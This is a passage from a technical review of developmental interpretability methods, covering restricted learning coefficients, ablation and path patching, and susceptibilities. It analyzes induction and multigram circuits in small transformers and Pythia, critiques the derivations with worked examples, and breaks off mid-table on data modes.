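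Ablation takes less computation than estimating the restricted coefficient, and it also separates several types of head. Ablation showed more clearly that head 0:0 does something unusual early in training, while the coefficients better distinguished head 1:6 and the current-token head 0:5 from the others.

### Source code and the two induction heads

Wang and colleagues predicted that the coefficients would rise on code for induction heads and fall for heads that store multigrams rare in code. Estimates on code from GitHub matched both predictions. These are the clearest predictions in the paper, though the researchers don't say whether they made them before running the estimates. The predictions also don't test complexity specifically, because if a head matters more on code, ablating it should have a larger effect there too.

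The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly identical coefficients on the training data at the end of training, but on code the coefficient of 1:6 was clearly higher, which the researchers had not predicted. They inferred that 1:6 specializes in the kinds of repetition that are common in code. To check this, they removed each head in turn (ablation) and looked at the contexts where the loss rose most. The contexts for 1:6 had more punctuation and special characters than those for 1:7.

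Here, a difference between coefficients led to a prediction that the researchers then checked by another method. The check was informal, since they judged example contexts by reading them. A stronger test would measure how much removing each head raises the loss on code and on ordinary prose.

A second check concerns when the two induction heads form. On code, the coefficient of 1:6 peaks several thousand steps later than that of 1:7, which suggests that 1:6 forms later. To test this, Wang and colleagues used the in-context learning score, the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, which drops as a network learns to use earlier text. When they ablated 1:7, leaving 1:6 as the only induction head, the drop coincided with the peak in the coefficient of 1:6, and when they ablated 1:6 instead, it coincided with the peak for 1:7. The coefficient computed by varying the weights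 of both heads together peaked at the end of the drop in the intact network.

The extra networks provide little evidence about this division of labor. Only one of the three has two induction heads, and Wang and colleagues do not report whether one of those heads specializes more in code.

They also compared abstracts from different scientific fields, this time letting all the weights vary. The coefficient was highest for mathematics, followed by computer science, physics and economics. They write that the order did not surprise them, but they had no separate measure of how complex the abstracts are.

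### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues reasoned that if heads in different layers learn to cooperate on complicated multigrams, the cooperation should begin around LM3, when the network stops behaving like a one-layer network. They thought this cooperation might also displace what the heads had stored about simple multigrams. To look for this, they estimated each head's coefficient using a one-layer transformer's predictions as the target.

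These estimates stayed close to the ones on the training data at first and fell below them from around LM3. The previous-token, current-token and induction heads had some of the largest relative declines. Wang and colleagues could easily explain these, because those heads help predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 and later serve other functions. The first-layer multigram heads declined just as strongly. This was surprising because ablation showed that they mainly predict multigrams throughout training. Their coefficients began to fall during LM3, while those of the second-layer multigram heads were still rising and declined only in LM5, by much less.

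Wang and colleagues proposed that the first-layer multigram heads lose some of their simple multigrams and start passing information to the second-layer multigram heads, an arrangement they call the multigram circuit. Sampler drift could also lower these estimates, so the case for the circuit depends on three other kinds of evidence.

Particular patterns move between heads during training. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helps complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By the end of training, those words are no longer among the predictions most affected by removing 0:7. Removing it now mainly makes the model worse at closing brackets, as removing 1:5 does. Head 0:0 predicts the "ago" in "one year ago" at step 8,500. By the end, 1:0 does this instead, and 0:0 predicts "ago" only inside words such as "Santiago".

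The most direct evidence comes from path patching, which tests whether one head depends on others. Wang and colleagues used made-up sentences with parentheses and proceeded in two steps:

1. They ran the network with the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads replaced by their averages, and saved the output of 1:5.
2. They ran the network normally, but with the saved output in place of the usual output of 1:5.

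Any increase in loss must come from 1:5 losing its input from those heads, because the rest of the network received the normal outputs. For nested brackets, the loss rose at about the point in training when the researchers expected the change of roles. For simple brackets, the procedure also raised the loss somewhat during LM4, but the effect was small by the end of training. Closing simple brackets thus seems to require little input from the first-layer multigram heads, while closing nested ones does depend on it.

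The remaining evidence comes from the weights themselves. A K-composition score measures how strongly a later head's choice of where to attend depends on the directions in which an earlier head writes:

K-composition = ‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / ( ‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖ )

Here W_OV describes how the earlier head transforms what it reads into what it writes, and W_QK describes how the later head matches positions. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score between multigram heads in the two layers falls during LM2 and rises again during LM4. Over the same period, the scores between first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads begin to fall.

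The path-patching result shows that 1:5 relies on the first layer for nested brackets. It doesn't show which first-layer heads matter, because the experiment disabled all five multigram heads there at once. The composition scores show that the layers are suitably connected, but not what information passes between them. Wang and colleagues report neither test for the other three networks. Hoogland says in the interview that the group still does not fully understand the model.

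The circuit also changes in LM5. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still describes the main developments of this stage as undetermined. Head 0:5's composition with the second-layer multigram heads rises sharply toward the end of LM4 and falls just as sharply early in LM5. Wang and colleagues do not know what this head is for.

The coefficients drew attention to the first-layer multigram heads, but the expected timing came from earlier studies of the same completed training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly reports that, more generally, researchers have matched changes in the LLC to known events once training was over, but nobody has yet used it to predict a transition before it happened.

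### A bracket circuit in a larger model

Timaeus, the research organization that Hoogland directs, planned to follow up this work in 2025 with susceptibilities, which can detect finer changes in the data. Ji and colleagues have since independently tested component-restricted coefficients. They studied bracket matching in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights. The model has 144 components, of which 128 are attention heads and 16 are feed-forward blocks.

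They first identified a circuit of 26 components using only interventions. Removing the part of the components' output that encodes which brackets are open cut accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at about 60%. They then estimated a coefficient for each of the 144 components, using the behavioral loss and a sampler that stays closer to the trained weights than SGLD did in this model.

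On synthetic strings of brackets, the coefficients ranked the components much as ablation did. The rank correlation was 0.64 overall (1 would mean identical orders) and 0.51 among attention heads. On brackets in natural text, it fell to 0.16 overall and −0.18 among heads. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, against 5,493 in the synthetic one, and Ji and colleagues had identified the circuit on synthetic strings. When the sampler perturbed every weight by the same typical amount, instead of in proportion to the usual size of weights in its group, the overall correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text.

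These estimates mostly measure steepness. Their ranking almost perfectly matched that of the Fisher trace, the sum of the curvatures of the behavioral loss. The exact coefficient does not depend on steepness, but the effect of ablation does. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model outputs s·θ with unit Gaussian noise, and training has set θ to 1. The exact coefficient is 1/2 for any nonzero s, but ablating θ by setting it to zero raises the behavioral loss by s²/2, which can be very small or very large.

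The researchers also computed the curvature-based estimate at a much higher inverse temperature, where it is closer to a count of constrained directions because directions with little curvature count too. They compared its changes between neighboring checkpoints with changes in the effect of ablation. After adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights, the training step and the Fisher trace, the typical correlation was 0.47 for components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for components inside it. They explain this by saying that a component in the circuit gains influence mainly along directions that the data already constrain. On this account, a head can become more important for matching brackets without becoming more complex.

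The eight heads in Pythia's first layer show the same gap between importance and complexity. Their estimated coefficient as a group was 3.90, slightly below the sum of their separate estimates, 4.14. But removing all eight at once did far more damage than removing each one separately did in total, because the other heads can compensate when only one is missing.

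## Susceptibilities: how the posterior responds when the data shift

Susceptibilities measure how an average over the localized posterior would change if the training data shifted slightly toward some other data. They avoid two problems with restricted coefficients. A restricted coefficient needs a separate sampling run for every pairing of a component with a dataset, and its definition fails when the trained weights do not minimize the loss on that dataset.

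The term comes from physics, where a magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material's magnetization responds to a weak magnetic field. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, illustrate the idea with the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets called spins. Each spin points up or down, and neighbors tend to align. They built a wall down the middle of a 20-by-20 grid by removing all but one spin from a column, with the remaining spin serving as a gap. A weak field on a single spin in the left half would bias that spin, then its neighbors, and so on, but little of the effect would get past the wall. Instead of applying a field, they simulated 20,000 random configurations of the undisturbed grid at each temperature and measured how the total magnetization of each half varied together with the chosen spin. At intermediate temperatures, this joint variation reached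 25 times or more the strength in the left half that it had in the right. Near the temperature at which the whole grid begins to align, the ratio fell toward 1. Except near that temperature, fluctuations alone showed which side of the wall the spin was on.

In a neural network, the weights replace the spins, the loss replaces the energy, a shift in the data replaces the field, and draws from the localized posterior replace the random configurations.

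### The covariance formula

Let q be the training distribution and q′ the probe distribution, toward which the data shift. Moving a fraction h of the way gives the mixture

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

Loss is an average over data, so the loss on the mixture is the same mixture of the two losses:

L_h(w) = L(w) + h · ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w)

An observable is any function φ(w) of the weights. Write ⟨φ⟩_h for its average over the localized posterior built from L_h, and ⟨φ⟩ for the average at h = 0. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Small Language Models with Susceptibilities*, the first version of *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility of φ as

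χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h / dh, at h = 0

Taken literally, this would require sampling from a second posterior for the shifted data. A short calculation removes the need. The posterior average is a ratio of two integrals, ∫ φ P_h dw divided by ∫ P_h dw, with

P_h(w) = exp( −nβ L_h(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w₀‖² )

1. The shift h appears only inside the exponent, so the derivative of P_h with respect to h is −nβ · ΔL · P_h.
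2. At h = 0, the derivative of the numerator, divided by the denominator, is therefore −nβ⟨φ ΔL⟩. The derivative of the denominator, divided by the denominator itself, is −nβ⟨ΔL⟩.
3. The quotient rule combines them: d⟨φ⟩_h/dh = −nβ( ⟨φ ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ ).

The bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Dividing by nβ gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains the formula by picturing the posterior as a cloud of draws. Shifting the data multiplies the weight of each draw by exp(−nβh ΔL), up to a common factor. Draws with above-average ΔL lose weight and the others gain it. If φ tends to be high where ΔL is high, the average of φ falls.

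A model with one weight shows the formula at work. Training has set the weight to w₀ = 0. The training loss is w²/2, which has curvature 1, and the loss on the probe data is 2w², which has curvature 4. Set nβ = 10, leave out the localization term, and use the training loss as the observable. The draws follow a Gaussian of variance 0.1, so the variance of w² is 2 · 0.1² = 0.02. The loss difference ΔL is 1.5w², and

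χ = −Cov(w²/2, 1.5w²) = −0.75 · 0.02 = −0.015

The definition gives the same answer. On the mixture, the loss has curvature 1 + 3h, the draws have variance 0.1/(1 + 3h), and the average training loss is 0.05/(1 + 3h). Its slope at h = 0 is −0.15, and dividing by 10 gives −0.015.

This is a first-order response, so it describes only small shifts. Extending the slope of −0.15 to h = 1 would predict an average training loss of −0.10, which is impossible here, instead of the true value of 0.0125.

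The covariance formula uses only draws from the posterior for the original data. It doesn't require retraining the network or sampling on the probe data, and the trained weights do not have to minimize the loss on q′. The 10% shift that Baker and colleagues use therefore matters little. It multiplies ΔL by 0.1, which divides every susceptibility by ten and changes nothing else apart from sampling noise.

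### One component, one token

To study a component C, we need an observable that depends on that component's weights alone. As before, v stands for the weights inside C and u for all the others. Baker and colleagues use the component loss

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u₀) · [ L(w) − L(w₀) ]

The first factor is a Dirac delta function that restricts the average to the slice of weight space where every weight outside C keeps its trained value. The second factor measures how much the training loss rises when the weights in C change. Averaging this second factor over samples from the slice and multiplying by nβ gives the usual estimate of the weight-restricted coefficient.

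The probe can be as narrow as a single token. Let ℓ_xy(w) be the loss on token y in context x. The per-token susceptibility is

χ_xy = −Cov( φ, ℓ_xy − L )

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a per-token susceptibility is, up to a factor of the size of the shift, the response to giving one token in one context more weight in the training data. Averaging the per-token susceptibilities over a data distribution q′ gives the susceptibility to a shift toward q′. A researcher who has them for a large sample of text can therefore later work out the response to many different shifts. Their average over the training distribution is zero, because shifting the data toward their current distribution changes nothing.

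Baker and colleagues checked that the two kinds of estimate agree. For every dataset and every head in the small transformer, they compared the average per-token susceptibility with the susceptibility measured for a 10% shift toward the whole dataset. The correlation was 0.958, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 9.794, compared with the 10 expected from a 10% shift. This is a good check on the arithmetic and the sampling noise, though both estimates would share any bias in the sampler.

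The response matrix has tokens or datasets on one axis and components on the other. Elliott and Murfet use a second Ising grid to show what such a matrix can reveal. The grid's left half, A, is open, and a horizontal wall divides its right half into an upper region B and a lower region C. They chose two spins in each region and computed the covariance of each spin with each region's magnetization.

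- Every spin varied most strongly with its own region, with covariances of about 25 to 41.
- Spins in B had covariances of only about 0 to 1 with region C, and spins in C had equally small ones with B.
- The upper spin in A had a covariance of 15 with B and 3 with C. For the lower spin the values were 4 and 13.

The table reveals the wall and even the rough position of the spins within A. The hope is that in the network, tokens can serve as the spins and attention heads as the regions. The observable φ can also be the loss on another token, rather than a quantity tied to a component. The susceptibility is then a Bayesian influence function, which measures how one training example affects the prediction of another.

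### What the sign means

If random changes to a head's weights that raise the training loss also tend to raise the loss on a certain token, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues then conclude that the head supports the token. If those changes tend to lower the loss on the token, the susceptibility is positive, and they conclude that the head suppresses it. They interpret the signs this way after standardizing the susceptibilities, which at its simplest means subtracting each component's mean over all tokens.

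The sign convention is easy to get backward because a negative susceptibility indicates support. A table in the first version of the paper adds to the confusion, because there a positive susceptibility means that the component is attracted to a pattern. The table covers shifts that make the pattern rarer, such as a move from web text to code, which reduces the number of common English phrases. These shifts reverse the sign of the covariance for the same relationship between the component and the pattern.

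A positive value does not always mean suppression. The per-token formula splits into two parts:

χ_xy = −Cov(φ, ℓ_xy) + Cov(φ, L)

The second part is the same for every token. Over the training distribution, the first part averages to −Cov(φ, L), so the whole expression already has a mean of zero. Subtracting the mean over tokens therefore does not change it, although Elliott and Murfet write that this removes the second part. A value of zero means that the token is average, not that the head does not affect it.

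In the one-weight example, a token whose loss has curvature k has a susceptibility of −0.005(k − 1), which is +0.003 for k = 0.4. Moving the weight away from zero still makes this token harder to predict, so the weight supports it, but less than it supports the average token. To establish that the weight suppresses a token, a researcher would have to check the sign of Cov(φ, ℓ_xy) itself.

Even as a relative measure, the sign can be informative. Hitchcock and colleagues, whose percolation experiment came up earlier, also trained a transformer to predict the motion of colliding particles. They had no separate dataset with more collisions, so they weighted each state x of the particles by exp(hψ(x)), where ψ is the total force of all the collisions in that state. The susceptibility then becomes

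χ = −Cov_w( φ, Cov_x( ψ(x), ℓ(x, w) ) )

with the outer covariance over draws of the weights and the inner one over the data. For the attention heads taken together, the susceptibility was positive early in training. It turned negative just as the model's error on colliding particles was falling rapidly. In terms of the covariance, changes to the heads that hurt prediction in general had begun to hurt it more in states with strong collisions. When Hitchcock and colleagues let all the weights vary, the susceptibility stayed flat and gave no sign of the new ability.

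### Two sampling chains and a missing factor

Draws from the full posterior almost never land on the slice where u = u₀, so the component loss requires a second kind of draw. Baker and colleagues run one set of SGLD chains that moves only the component's weights and another that moves all the weights. For each draw, let K be the rise in the training loss, Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w₀), and let D be the gap ℓ_xy(w) − Lₙ(w). The estimate is

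χ̂ = −mean_C(K · D) + mean_C(K) · mean_all(D)

Here mean_C is the average over the component chains and mean_all is the average over the unrestricted ones. The unrestricted chains are needed because extra weight on a token changes the normalization of the whole posterior, which is an integral over all the network's weights. For a whole dataset, D is the loss on the shifted data minus the loss on the training data.

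The same draws can be reused for every token and dataset. For 16 heads, a researcher needs 17 sets of chains per checkpoint regardless of the number of probes, and each additional probe only requires computing its losses on the existing draws. Data-restricted coefficients for 16 heads on 13 datasets would take 208 sets. Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, with four chains of 200 draws for whole datasets and 100 draws for single tokens. They report that one checkpoint with all 384 heads cost around $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, which are in the same family as Pythia-1B.

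The estimator leaves out a factor that belongs to the definition. Elliott and Murfet show that the true susceptibility of the component loss is

χ_C = (Z_C / Z) · χ̃_C

where χ̃_C is the quantity that the two chains estimate. Z is the integral of exp(−nβL) times the prior over all the weights, and Z_C is the same integral over the component's weights alone. Their ratio is the density of the posterior on the slice. No one computes it, and it differs from one component to another, so the raw estimates cannot show which of two heads responds more strongly.

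Gordon and colleagues standardize the values for each component by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The missing factor cancels because it is the same for every token and so scales the values and their standard deviation equally. Standardizing also removes real differences in strength between components. A head that hardly responds to any data ends up with the same spread as one that responds strongly, and standardizing amplifies its sampling noise along with its signal.

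Gordon and colleagues then subtract each token's mean over all the components, because a response common to all the heads would otherwise dominate the distances between tokens. The two-chain formula itself can produce such a common response. For example, suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the training loss (u² + v²)/2, where v is the component. A token with the loss (4u² + v²)/2 depends on v exactly as the training loss does. With nβ = 10 and no localization term, the component chains have u = 0, so D is always 0 and the first term of the estimate vanishes. But the mean of K is 0.05, and D averages 0.15 over the unrestricted chains, so the estimate is 0.05 · 0.15 = +0.0075.

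By the sign convention, the positive value would seem to mean that v suppresses this token, though v treats it like any other. The value is positive because extra weight on this token steepens the loss along u, which concentrates the posterior around u₀ and increases its density on the slice. In a real network, nearly all the weights lie outside any given head, so the effect could be large. It depends on the token through mean_all(D), which is the same for every head, so it shifts all the heads' values in the same direction. Subtracting the token's mean over components should remove much of it. After the subtraction, a negative value means that, compared with its response to other tokens, the head supports this token more than the other heads do.

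### Is a susceptibility the rate of change of a restricted coefficient?

Baker and colleagues relate the susceptibility of the component loss to the rate at which the restricted coefficient changes as the data shift. If that were the whole story, a susceptibility would show directly whether new data make a component more or less complex. The one-weight example rules this out. With the curvature and variance found above, the estimated coefficient on the mixture is

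10 · ½ · (1 + 3h) · 0.1/(1 + 3h) = 1/2

This is also the exact coefficient for every h, so the coefficient's rate of change is zero, while the susceptibility is −0.015.

The two differ because the shift enters the coefficient in two places. It changes the posterior that supplies the draws, and it changes the loss that the estimator averages over those draws. The susceptibility of a fixed observable includes only the first effect. Differentiating both gives

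dλ̂/dh = (nβ)² · χ + nβ · ⟨ ΔL − ΔL(w₀) ⟩

In the example, the first term is 100 · (−0.015) = −1.5 and the second is 10 · 0.15 = +1.5. The shift narrows the posterior, which lowers the average training loss. But the loss on the mixture is steeper, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Baker and colleagues let the observable change with h when they derive the link in an appendix. The first version of their paper also extends the covariance formula to such observables by treating the additional term as a remainder of order 1/n. For an excess loss, though, the covariance and the additional term are both of order 1/(nβ)², so neither is negligible next to the other. Hitchcock and colleagues use the loss L_h as their observable and also leave the additional term in the remainder, so their covariances measure the response of the loss function at one fixed h.

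With localization, the susceptibility and the change in the estimated coefficient can have opposite signs. In the example, setting γ = 10 reduces the variance of the draws to 0.05. The susceptibility is then −0.00375, but the estimated coefficient rises at a rate of +0.375 as the data shift. It rises because the shift increases the curvature of the loss relative to the strength of the localization term, which holds the draws near w₀.

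Another problem is that the exact coefficient does not change smoothly. It is always a rational number, so along a path of mixtures it can only stay constant or jump. For example, mixing a training loss of w⁴ with a probe loss of w² gives the loss (1 − h)w⁴ + hw². As with the earlier loss c²w² + w⁴, any quadratic term raises the exact coefficient from 1/4 to 1/2, so it jumps as soon as h rises above 0 and has no derivative at h = 0.

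The estimate changes smoothly at any finite nβ. Without localization, its rate of change at h = 0 in this example is about 0.17 · √(nβ), which is 0.53 at nβ = 10 and 5.3 at nβ = 1,000. This rate grows without limit as nβ increases and the estimator approaches the exact coefficient. The susceptibility at nβ = 10 is about −0.003. A susceptibility is best understood as a response measured at the scale that nβ and γ set, because there is no exact rate of change for it to approximate.

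### Which features of the landscape matter

Elliott and Murfet work out what a susceptibility depends on when the training loss has positive curvature in every direction. Let μᵢ be the curvature in direction i. For two observables that have slopes φᵢ and ψᵢ at the trained weights,

Cov(φ, ψ) ≈ (1/nβ) · Σᵢ φᵢψᵢ / μᵢ

Dividing by μᵢ gives the flattest directions the most weight. Draws spread farthest where the loss rises slowly, so an observable that varies along those directions fluctuates most. A token has a large susceptibility if the network can change its prediction of that token with little harm to its overall performance. This approximation fails when some curvatures are zero, but the covariance still exists and the sampler can still estimate it.

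The loss observable behaves differently because the training loss has no slope at its minimum. The expression above is then zero, and the first terms that remain are of order 1/(nβ)²:

χ_xy ≈ −1/(2(nβ)²) · [ Σᵢ (kᵢ − μᵢ)/μᵢ − Σᵢ (sᵢ/μᵢ) · Σⱼ Tᵢⱼⱼ/μⱼ ]

Here sᵢ and kᵢ are the slope and curvature of the token's loss in direction i. Tᵢⱼⱼ, a third derivative of the training loss, measures how its curvature in direction j changes as the weights move in direction i. The first sum compares the token's curvature with the average. The second sum is the cubic term, through which the token's slopes affect the result.

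The earlier model, with correct answers 1 on type A and −1 on type B, shows why the slope of ΔL alone has no effect when the observable is the training loss. The training loss is w² + 1 and the loss on type A is (w − 1)², so ΔL = −2w. With φ = w as the observable, the susceptibility toward type A is 1/(nβ). The average weight moves at a rate of 1 as h increases, which matches the movement of the minimum from 0 to h. With the training loss as the observable, the susceptibility is zero, because draws to the left and right of the minimum with the same training loss are equally common and the effects of the slope cancel out.

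A cubic term breaks this symmetry. If the training loss rises more slowly on the right, draws with a high training loss lie farther to the right on average. The loss on type A is lower there, so the two losses become negatively correlated, and the susceptibility toward type A is positive.

Elliott and Murfet argue that the curvature sum carries no structural information because it averages to zero over the training distribution. They conclude that a purely quadratic loss would give no structured response, and that the structure Baker and colleagues found in their response matrix is direct evidence of a cubic term. They are right that the exact coefficient does not respond when the loss stays quadratic, since it remains 1/2 per direction. But the susceptibility of the loss is a different quantity, and it is −0.015 in the one-weight example, where the loss is purely quadratic. That value comes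 entirely from the curvature sum, which averages to zero over the training data but not over the probe data.

Suppose that a tenth of the training data has curvature 4 and the rest has curvature 2/3, for an average of 1. The per-token susceptibilities are −0.015 for the first group and about +0.0017 for the second. They cancel when weighted by group size, but a plot of the individual values would still show two clean clusters, even with no cubic term in the loss. If different tokens steepened the loss along the weights of different heads, a quadratic model could produce a response matrix with blocks like those of the Ising grid. Structure in the matrix can therefore reflect differences in curvature between kinds of data as well as the higher-order shape of the loss.

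The localization term also changes which directions count. With it, a direction's part of the curvature sum contributes

−μ(k − μ) / ( 2(nβμ + γ)² )

to the susceptibility of the loss. For a given difference k − μ, this is largest in size when μ = γ/nβ, which is 10 at the settings that Baker and colleagues used. A direction with curvature 0.1 contributes only about 4% as much. The draws cannot spread far enough along such a direction for the training loss to change noticeably, so for this observable the flattest directions nearly drop out instead of dominating.

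## Patterns that susceptibilities found in small language models

Baker and colleagues looked for structure in the response matrix of the small transformer at the end of training. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which include source code, patents, court opinions, emails and mathematics problems. They analyzed the two layers separately, so in each layer's matrix, each token in its context gave a row of eight per-token susceptibilities, one for each attention head.

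They used principal component analysis (PCA), which treats each row as a point in eight-dimensional space. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread most, the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each component has a loading for every head and a score for every token. Multiplying a token's score by a head's loading gives the component's contribution to that head's susceptibility for that token.

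To interpret a principal component, Baker and colleagues took the tokens with the most extreme scores and counted how many fit each of six patterns: word starts, middle parts of words, word endings, induction patterns, spacing, and closing brackets.

| Principal component | Variance, first layer | Variance, second layer | Main contrast between tokens | Main contrast between heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
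| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | None: all heads have similar loadings |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against induction patterns | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets against a mixture of other tokens | Bracket heads and a few others against the rest |

### The response that all heads share

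The first principal component is so large and uniform that the heads' columns are nearly the same. The average correlation between two heads is about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.99 in the second.

Baker and colleagues interpret the shared response as a sign that the network has learned to divide the stream of tokens into words. The tokenizer cuts "wavelength" into "wa", "vel" and "ength", so the network has to infer where words begin and end. They also found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and its loss, which suggests that the heads aren't simply responding to how predictable a token is. Predictability could have produced a similar pattern, since "ength" is easy to guess and the start of a new word usually isn't.

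Part of the shared response may come from the two-chain estimator, which can shift all the heads' values for a token in the same direction. Computing the estimator's two terms separately would show how much of the 95% or 99% comes from this shift.

### The induction circuit in the second principal component

The second principal component has positive loadings for the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4, the current-token head 0:5, and the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7, and negative loadings for all the other heads. Induction patterns have negative scores, so the component makes their tokens' susceptibilities more negative in these five heads and more positive in the others. A negative susceptibility indicates support, so Baker and colleagues conclude that the five heads, which form the induction circuit, support repeated sequences while the remaining heads suppress them. The roles are reversed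 for word endings.

These roles are relative to the other heads. Induction patterns also have positive scores on the first principal component, which is far larger than the second. In patent texts, induction patterns had higher susceptibilities than tokens in general for the multigram heads in the second layer and, to a lesser extent, for induction head 1:6. Taken literally, this upward shift would mean that 1:6 suppresses the repetitions it helps to predict. The second principal component supports the weaker conclusion that the circuit favors these tokens more than the other heads in the same layer do.

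The second principal component explains only 0.39% of the total variance, but it captures the largest difference between heads in the data. The first component explains the most variance but shows almost nothing about how heads differ from one another. With the first component removed, the second accounts for 39% of the remaining variance in the first layer and 45% in the second layer.

Such a small share could be noise. Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten independent samples of tokens, and the loadings changed little. This check varied only the tokens, so it doesn't measure the noise from SGLD. The three additional networks, trained from other random starting points, provide better evidence. Different heads perform induction in each of them, yet in all four networks the heads with positive loadings are the ones in the induction circuit. Eight heads can be split into two groups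 in 127 ways, so a match in both layers of four networks is very unlikely to be chance.

The researchers already knew from attention patterns and ablation which heads to expect, so their result is a successful test of the method, not the discovery of a circuit. Someone unfamiliar with induction would have seen two groups of heads and two lists of tokens, but would have had no ready-made category for the repeated sequences. PCA also only groups heads that respond alike, so it can't show that the previous-token heads pass information to the induction heads, which is what makes them a circuit. A stronger test would change the training data along this principal component and check whether the circuit changes.

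Two choices also make the match cleaner. First, the usual description of an induction circuit contains no current-token head, but *Embryology of a Language Model*, a later paper by the same group, defines the circuit to include 0:5. Second, the analysis treats the layers separately. When the later paper put all 16 heads in one matrix, the second principal component mainly separated the first layer from the second. The circuit's heads still had the highest loadings within their own layers, but the signs of their loadings alone no longer identified them.

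The third principal component matches earlier findings less closely. Closing brackets have strongly negative scores in both layers, and five heads have positive loadings, including the bracket heads 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5. Earlier ablation experiments had linked a fourth head, 1:4, to verb phrases and to the punctuation in web addresses. Baker and colleagues suggest that the slashes in a web address could count as a kind of bracket, though they call this head's role unclear.

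They also ran PCA on susceptibilities for whole datasets at 29 checkpoints during training. The first principal component was again uniform and explained 85.78% of the variance. The second (10.76%) separated the second layer's multigram heads from previous-token head 0:1, and the third (1.63%) loaded strongly on both induction heads. Because a dataset's susceptibility is an average of per-token ones, this analysis tests how robust the pattern is, but it isn't fully independent evidence.

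It is less clear what a head does when it "supports" a token. Baker and colleagues tested the simplest possibility, that the head's output directly raises the token's probability. They multiplied each head's output weights by the table that turns vectors into token probabilities, which gives the direct effect of each of the head's internal dimensions on every token. They then averaged these effects over the dimensions and found almost no relationship with the average susceptibilities. However, the test is weak because the averages depend on arbitrary signs. Reversing the sign of one internal dimension in both the value weights and the output weights reverses that dimension's direct effects but leaves the head's behavior unchanged.

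### How the pattern forms during training

*Embryology of a Language Model* follows the same response matrix through training, using 260,000 tokens from 13 datasets. The researchers plotted the matrix's rows with UMAP, an algorithm that places high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions so that close neighbors stay close. UMAP can distort the distances between groups, and some settings produce groups that do not exist in the data. The researchers therefore varied its main setting, the number of neighbors, from 15 to the equivalent of about 8,000 and ignored any pattern that did not appear every time.

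At the end of training, the points form a long, thin shape. Its length corresponds to the first principal component, with tokens of high average susceptibility at one end. Its thickness corresponds to the second component, with induction patterns on one side and word endings on the other.

The body is thinner early in training. At step 900, the first principal component accounts for 98.81% of the variance, compared with 95.19% at the end. The remaining variance, which reflects differences between heads, grows about fourfold, from 1.2% to 4.8%. Tokens of different types are still mixed together at step 900, but over the next 8,000 steps, word starts move toward one end of the body and word endings toward the other.

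Induction patterns separate later. Their average susceptibility is slightly negative until about step 2,000, then rises slowly at first and faster from shortly before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second principal component's share of the variance among induction patterns grows from 2.3% to 6.4%, and the body visibly thickens. This timing agrees with earlier measurements of the same network, in which the composition between previous-token heads and induction heads begins to grow around step 2,000 and speeds up at about step 8,500. Most of the improvement in using earlier text comes in the stage that follows.

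The researchers also found a structure they had not been looking for, which they call the spacing fin. By the end of training, some of the spacing tokens form a thin sheet that sticks out from the body. The sheet consists of spaces that follow other spaces, as in indented code. The farther out a token lies, the more spaces come before it, and a few near the rim follow hundreds. The average susceptibilities of individual heads also change steadily with the number of preceding spaces, so the fin is not an artifact of the drawing.

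They suggest that the network has developed a way to count spaces, probably spread over many heads, but they don't explain how it works. Counting would produce a graded response like this one, but so would growing more confident, as the run gets longer, that another space will follow. Distinguishing the two would take an experiment on the heads.

The fin also shows that share of variance is a poor measure of how interesting a pattern is. The fin is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, and each later component accounts for at most 0.33% of the variance.

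All four networks develop a fin and a similar overall shape. In two of them, the spacing tokens break away from the body and later reattach, while in the other two they never break away. The fin may depend on their tokenizer, which usually represents each space in a run as a separate token. The tokenizer for the Pythia models has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so a network using it has less need to count spaces one at a time.

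### Modes: patterns in the data distribution

The same token can have very different susceptibilities in different contexts, because it can follow the preceding text for different reasons. Baker and colleagues found that, in scientific papers, "to" has positive susceptibilities for head 0:0 in ordinary English sentences and negative ones in the typesetting command that prints an arrow. In Hacker News discussions, slashes have positive susceptibilities for head 1:7 in web addresses and negative ones in phrases such as "saving/committing".

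*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) defines such reasons mathematically. The definition starts with a table that has a column for each context of a fixed length and a row for each possible next token. Each entry is the probability that the row's token follows the column's context, and each column is multiplied by the square root of how often its context occurs. A singular value decomposition then writes the table as a sum of simpler tables, called modes. Each mode combines one pattern over contexts with one pattern over next tokens, and its singular value is its strength.

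Gordon and colleagues work through a small example with three equally common contexts, all of which end in a full stop. The next token is always a capitalized word after the first context, always a newline after the second, and either one with equal probability after the third. The decomposition has two modes, whose contributions add up to the probabilities.

| Context | Next token | From the shared mode | From the contrast mode | Probability |
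|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a capital | Capital | 1/2 | +1/2 | 1 |
| Always a capital | Newline | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Always a newline | Capital | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
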